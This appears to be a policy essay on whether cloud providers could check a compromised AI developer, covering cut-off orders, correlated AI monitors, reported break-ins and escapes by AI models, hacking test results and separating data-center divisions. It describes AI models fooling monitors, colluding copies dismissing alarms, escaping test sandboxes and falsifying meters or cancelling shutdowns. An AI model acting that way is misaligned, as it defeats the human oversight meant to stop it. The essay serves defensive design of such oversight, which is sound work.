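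Microsoft, Google and AWS all kept working with Anthropic. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Pentagon, according to a statement that KQ2 published. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google said it understood that it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, and that AWS told customers much the same. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* adds that Amazon kept offering Claude even in GovCloud, its separate cloud for government work.

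Their narrow reading had a legal basis. Anthropic argued that the statute covered only work on specific Pentagon contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Palantir, a military contractor, did have to stop using Claude in its military software. AppleInsider reports that a trade group whose members include Microsoft and Google wrote to the Pentagon about the designation. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

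The providers did not abandon Anthropic under political pressure, which is reassuring for an honest developer. But the same habits could delay compliance with a justified order. If officials told Amazon in vague terms to stop supporting a compromised Anthropic, its lawyers might again look for the narrowest reading while the machines kept running. An order that named the clusters, the action and the deadline would leave the lawyers much less to interpret.

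The export control in June met no comparable resistance from the cloud companies. The Commerce Department barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, and AWS revoked access when asked. Google would have had to do the same for the version of Claude it runs, while Anthropic could itself withdraw the models from Microsoft Foundry. The control took effect quickly because Anthropic obeyed it and passed it on. It covered only customers' access to two models and did not require any provider to shut down Anthropic's own clusters.

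Foreign customers have begun to plan for orders of this kind. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. If developers also came to fear political cut-offs, they might spread their work over more suppliers and countries, or buy their own data centers. A justified order would then have less effect.

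Court review reduces this danger only if it is fast. The court ruled on Anthropic's designation almost six months after the Pentagon issued it, and a developer that had lost most of its computing power could hardly survive that long. An emergency order to cloud providers should therefore expire within a few days unless a judge who has seen the evidence renews it.

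## Whether the provider would stay independent of the developer's AI

A cloud provider can check a compromised developer only if the developer's AI does not also control the provider or advise the people who would have to act. Amazon's engineers might rely on Claude to judge whether something was wrong at Anthropic, or AI at Anthropic might break into Amazon's systems. Google, Meta and SpaceX each develop AI and own most of the data centers it runs in.

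### Providers that use the models they host

AI now writes much of the cloud companies' software. In April 2025 Satya Nadella estimated that it had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's projects. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share of Google's new code at more than 30 percent that month and at 75 percent a year later. Amazon has published no comparable share, but the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the company wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. These figures are only a rough guide to dependence, because they include suggestions that a person accepted line by line and don't separate the control plane from products such as a shopping app.

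A provider's independence also depends on whose AI its engineers use. Google's engineers mainly use Gemini, so Google is fairly well placed to check Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft use AI from developers they might have to stop. Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, launched with Claude models. Microsoft built its coding tools on OpenAI's models, and The Verge reported in January 2026 that Microsoft was also encouraging thousands of employees to use Anthropic's Claude Code.

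AI has also begun to change live cloud systems. According to the Financial Times, an AWS tool for tracking costs was down for 13 hours in one region in December 2025 after Kiro, which engineers had allowed to make changes, deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the AI, and later required a second person to review such changes.

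All three hyperscalers use developers' models for defense too. They were among the first members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 to find flaws in their software. Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff, initially ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. None of the three has published how much its staff rely on such models to decide which alarms to take seriously, though that would be more useful to know than the share of code.

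Suppose that AI at Anthropic and the assistant used by Amazon's security staff are copies of one Claude model with the same hidden aims. The AI starts sending data out of a research cluster. Amazon's meters record the traffic and an alarm goes off, but the Claude-based software that sorts alarms labels the traffic a routine transfer. An engineer who notices it anyway asks the assistant and gets the same answer. The copies could do this without communicating, as long as each recognized the situation and pursued the same outcome. The danger would be smaller if the hidden aims first appeared in a new model that Anthropic used only internally, because Amazon's staff would still be using an earlier release.

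Even a monitor with no hidden aims can fail if it accepts the suspect model's reasoning. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught Claude Mythos 5 breaking into outside systems during a security exercise. One AI monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated and the monitor accepted that description. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior. A provider should therefore base its alarms on power, traffic and commands where it can, since a developer's AI cannot lower a power meter's reading by argument.

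A second opinion from the same model adds little protection. Suppose two AI reviewers each wrongly dismiss 10 percent of real alarms. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both dismiss only 1 percent of real alarms. If they are copies of one model, they may dismiss nearly the same alarms, and the share that both dismiss stays close to 10 percent. Replacing one copy with a less accurate person, who misses 20 percent of real alarms but for unrelated reasons, cuts that share to 2 percent.

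Using another developer's model should also help, though less than in the ideal case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from different developers are much less likely to share a hidden aim than a blind spot, unless one learned from the other's output. Amazon could use its own Nova models to watch Anthropic's clusters, and Microsoft could use Claude to watch OpenAI's.

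Human sign-off helps only if the person sees evidence that hasn't been filtered by the suspect model. An engineer who approves a summary written by Claude is mostly approving Claude's judgment. Amazon could require two people to check the original monitoring data before anyone dismisses a serious alarm about Anthropic. It could also rehearse cutting Anthropic off without any AI tools, to find out whether its staff still know how.

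### Break-ins

A provider that used none of a developer's models could still lose control of its systems if the developer's AI broke into them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving four Claude models and seven runs, in which its AI broke into real organizations. The models were doing security exercises that required finding a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

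Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, and deleted records there. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it realized the target was real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

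In each run, a single copy pursued the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt by the copy to hide what it was doing. Anthropic had also turned off its released models' safeguards against hacking, as is usual in such tests. The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI can break into real companies, but weak evidence that it would do so as part of a plan to take over a cloud provider.

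OpenAI's models did work together. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, trying to cheat on a test, escaped an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to the timeline in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an agent left the first message for others on an internal OpenAI server in May, and OpenAI found and cleared the messages on July 4. The agents were exchanging messages again by July 8 and began attacking Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face detected the attack on July 13, and OpenAI discovered its models' part in it on July 19.

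The detection times support the case for outside checks. Hugging Face noticed the intruders within four days, while OpenAI had taken about eight weeks to find the messages on its own server. But Hugging Face was itself under attack, which is much easier to notice than an unapproved experiment on a tenant's machines.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, counts breaking into and out of systems as things AI has already done. Full escape and the infiltration of an organization from inside remain hypothetical. A compromised developer would be a case of infiltration, so the 2026 incidents show some of the skills it would require but are not examples of it.

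#### A hardened test network

Controlled tests better measure what AI can do against a careful defender. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

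*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, which is very little to an AI with access to a developer's budget. However, a real company might notice long before the thousandth attempt.

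| Tester | Target | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 | small, weakly defended network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs |
| AISI, December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | no successes |
| AISI, December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| AISI, December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22 percent, but the improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. The conditions favored the attacker in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automatic controls but no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network was smaller than most companies'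 and contained no cloud systems, so the test is only indirect evidence about AWS or Azure.

Tests on real products show clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. A hyperscaler's control plane probably resembles the top category more than Zero Energy, and people monitor it day and night.

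#### A hyperscaler's own breach

Human hackers have already beaten a major cloud provider's defenses. In May 2023, a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret used to verify users' logins, to break into email accounts that Microsoft hosted. The breach affected 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the breach "should never have occurred." At that time, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

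The State Department discovered the breach in June by studying its own records and told Microsoft. A provider can therefore lose control of something essential without knowing it, and a customer may be the first to find out. If the intruder were a compromised developer's AI, the customer best placed to notice might be that developer.

An AI that had broken into a provider's control plane might lift limits on outgoing traffic, falsify meter readings or cancel an order to stop a cluster, but it could not stop a technician from pulling out a cable. Providers could preserve this physical control by putting the switches and meters around a developer's clusters on a separate network, and by giving someone in each building the authority to disconnect a hall after a phone call.

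#### The weakest supplier

Neoclouds may be easier targets than hyperscalers. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that in 2026 Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said he expects the next agents that escape human control to target a neocloud, whose chips could run more copies of them. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their security and asked companies with strong security models to help them.

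Good evidence supports the first half of the warning, that neoclouds are often insecure. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. Some let them see information about other tenants, including banks, AI developers and a national intelligence agency. At one provider, they used two accounts of their own to show that a tenant could run programs on another tenant's machines. The flaws were mostly simple and publicly known, and the providers have since fixed them. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent breaches at Lightning AI, which rents out AI computing, and Fireworks, which runs models for other companies. Even if people carried out those attacks, AI could use the same kinds of weakness.

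No rogue agents are known to have taken over a neocloud, so the prediction that they would choose one rests on reasoning alone. That reasoning is sound but incomplete. A neocloud has the chips an AI would need and usually has fewer people guarding them. But an AI that needed only a few hundred copies of itself might prefer somewhere less conspicuous than a company that meters the use of its chips as its business.

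A developer with many suppliers also gives the AI more places to try to break into. If each of Anthropic's eight suppliers had an independent 5 percent chance of a serious break-in during a year, the chance of at least one would be about 34 percent. The 5 percent is invented, and the suppliers differ greatly. But one break-in might be enough, because an AI hidden on other tenants' machines at a neocloud would keep running after every supplier had halted Anthropic's rented machines.

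According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier developers insist on bare-metal clusters and generally give the neocloud's operators read-only access to the developer's systems. This keeps a careless or hacked neocloud away from the model weights, but it also weakens the neocloud as a check on the developer, because its operators would have little except the power and network controls if they had to intervene.

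### Whether AI helps defenders more

Defenders have AI too, and they have some natural advantages. A provider can search its own source code before an attacker sees it, fix a flaw everywhere at once, and collect records from every machine it runs. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and security, argues that AI has so far favored defenders because it helps them fix large numbers of bugs and monitor networks.

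When Hugging Face was attacked, for example, AI software that sorts security alerts first flagged the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. In a separate defensive exercise, AISI used frontier models to find mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems. The methods that took more human effort gave clearer and more useful results.

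Wider statistics are less impressive. Nanos and colleagues expected AI to have caused a surge in the number of flaws that companies find and disclose, but most of the figures they examined showed no significant change. Members of Project Glasswing did show a clear rise compared with similar organizations, but they also had a reason to publicize their fixes, and many flaws may never appear in public counts. More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 of only a "limited window" to prepare for AI attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Some of the signatories sell security products, so their urgency is partly marketing.

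Even if AI helps defenders in general, a provider defending against a compromised developer might face an attacker with a stronger model than any the developer had released. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded in every completed run, so being one model behind could matter a great deal. The provider might also have to stop using its best defensive model, because that model came from the developer under suspicion.

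Hugging Face lost access to the leading commercial models for a different reason. Their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency. A cloud provider could easily afford to do this, and should pick a model that none of its largest AI tenants made.

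Providers can still use a developer's AI for some tasks. Amazon can gain a lot from using Claude to search its software for flaws, as long as another model searches the same code in case Claude leaves some out. An engineer can confirm any flaw Claude reports and test the repair. Amazon has much less reason to let Claude judge alarms about Anthropic, because if Claude reports that Anthropic's clusters look normal, there may be nothing to test.

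### Developers that own their data centers

Amazon could at least use another company's model to monitor Anthropic, but Google has no such separation when it monitors itself. Gemini helps write code for Google, which runs Gemini's data centers and has long kept most of its code in one shared repository. AI that controlled part of Google's research might already have legitimate access to some of the systems Google would use to stop it.

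Meta and SpaceX also develop models largely in their own data centers. None of the three is completely self-sufficient, since Nanos and colleagues list all three among the companies that rent chips from neoclouds. Meta, for example, agreed in September 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion for computing. But CoreWeave can switch off only what it rents to Meta, and most of Meta's machines would keep running.

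Outside investigators can replace part of the missing check. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate it. They worked for six days and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. Anthropic has given METR wide access to records and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's own incidents. Reviews like these can expose problems that a company missed or preferred not to see. However, they began after the harm and at the company's invitation, and the investigators could not halt a cluster.

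A government order would go to the compromised company, and a power cut would only start its backup generators. The remaining option is to divide the company so that the people who run the data centers can act against the people and the AI that use them.

Britain tried something similar with its telephone network. BT owned the lines its rivals depended on, and they complained that it favored its own business. Under a 2017 agreement with the regulator, BT moved the network into Openreach, a legally separate company with its own staff and a mostly independent board. BT still owns Openreach and controls its overall budget. This shows that a company can give one division real independence under outside pressure, but Openreach only has to treat BT's rivals fairly, which is much easier than shutting BT down.

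At Google, a comparable division would control the power and network switches around the clusters that train Gemini. It could isolate a cluster for a day without permission from the research staff or the chief executive. Its engineers would have separate logins, and would decide whether to isolate a cluster without using Gemini or any software that only Gemini had reviewed. The division would report to independent directors, and only they could dismiss its head.

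Such a division might do better than an outside provider in a mild case, for example if AI were secretly using a few research machines. Its knowledge of the developer's work could then matter more than separate ownership. Google's own staff can see which team started a job and why, while Amazon sees little of what Anthropic runs on a bare-metal cluster. Google's staff could also compare running jobs with the list of approved work without negotiating over trade secrets.

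Separate ownership would matter more in an extreme case. Executives who trusted the AI could cut the division's budget, move its staff or persuade the directors that it had become an obstacle. They could do none of this to Amazon, although they might stop giving it new business. Google could make its division harder to dismantle by setting out the division's powers in a binding agreement with a regulator, as BT did.

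Anthropic is moving partway toward ownership with Anthropic Direct. It could still keep an outside check, because other firms will manage its leased data centers. To do so, it would have to leave the power and outer network switches under those firms' control and give them the right to isolate a cluster on reasonable suspicion. The firms would also need staff on duty at night and contracts that Anthropic could not end at short notice, so that an AI controlling Anthropic could not replace a firm that became suspicious before the firm acted.
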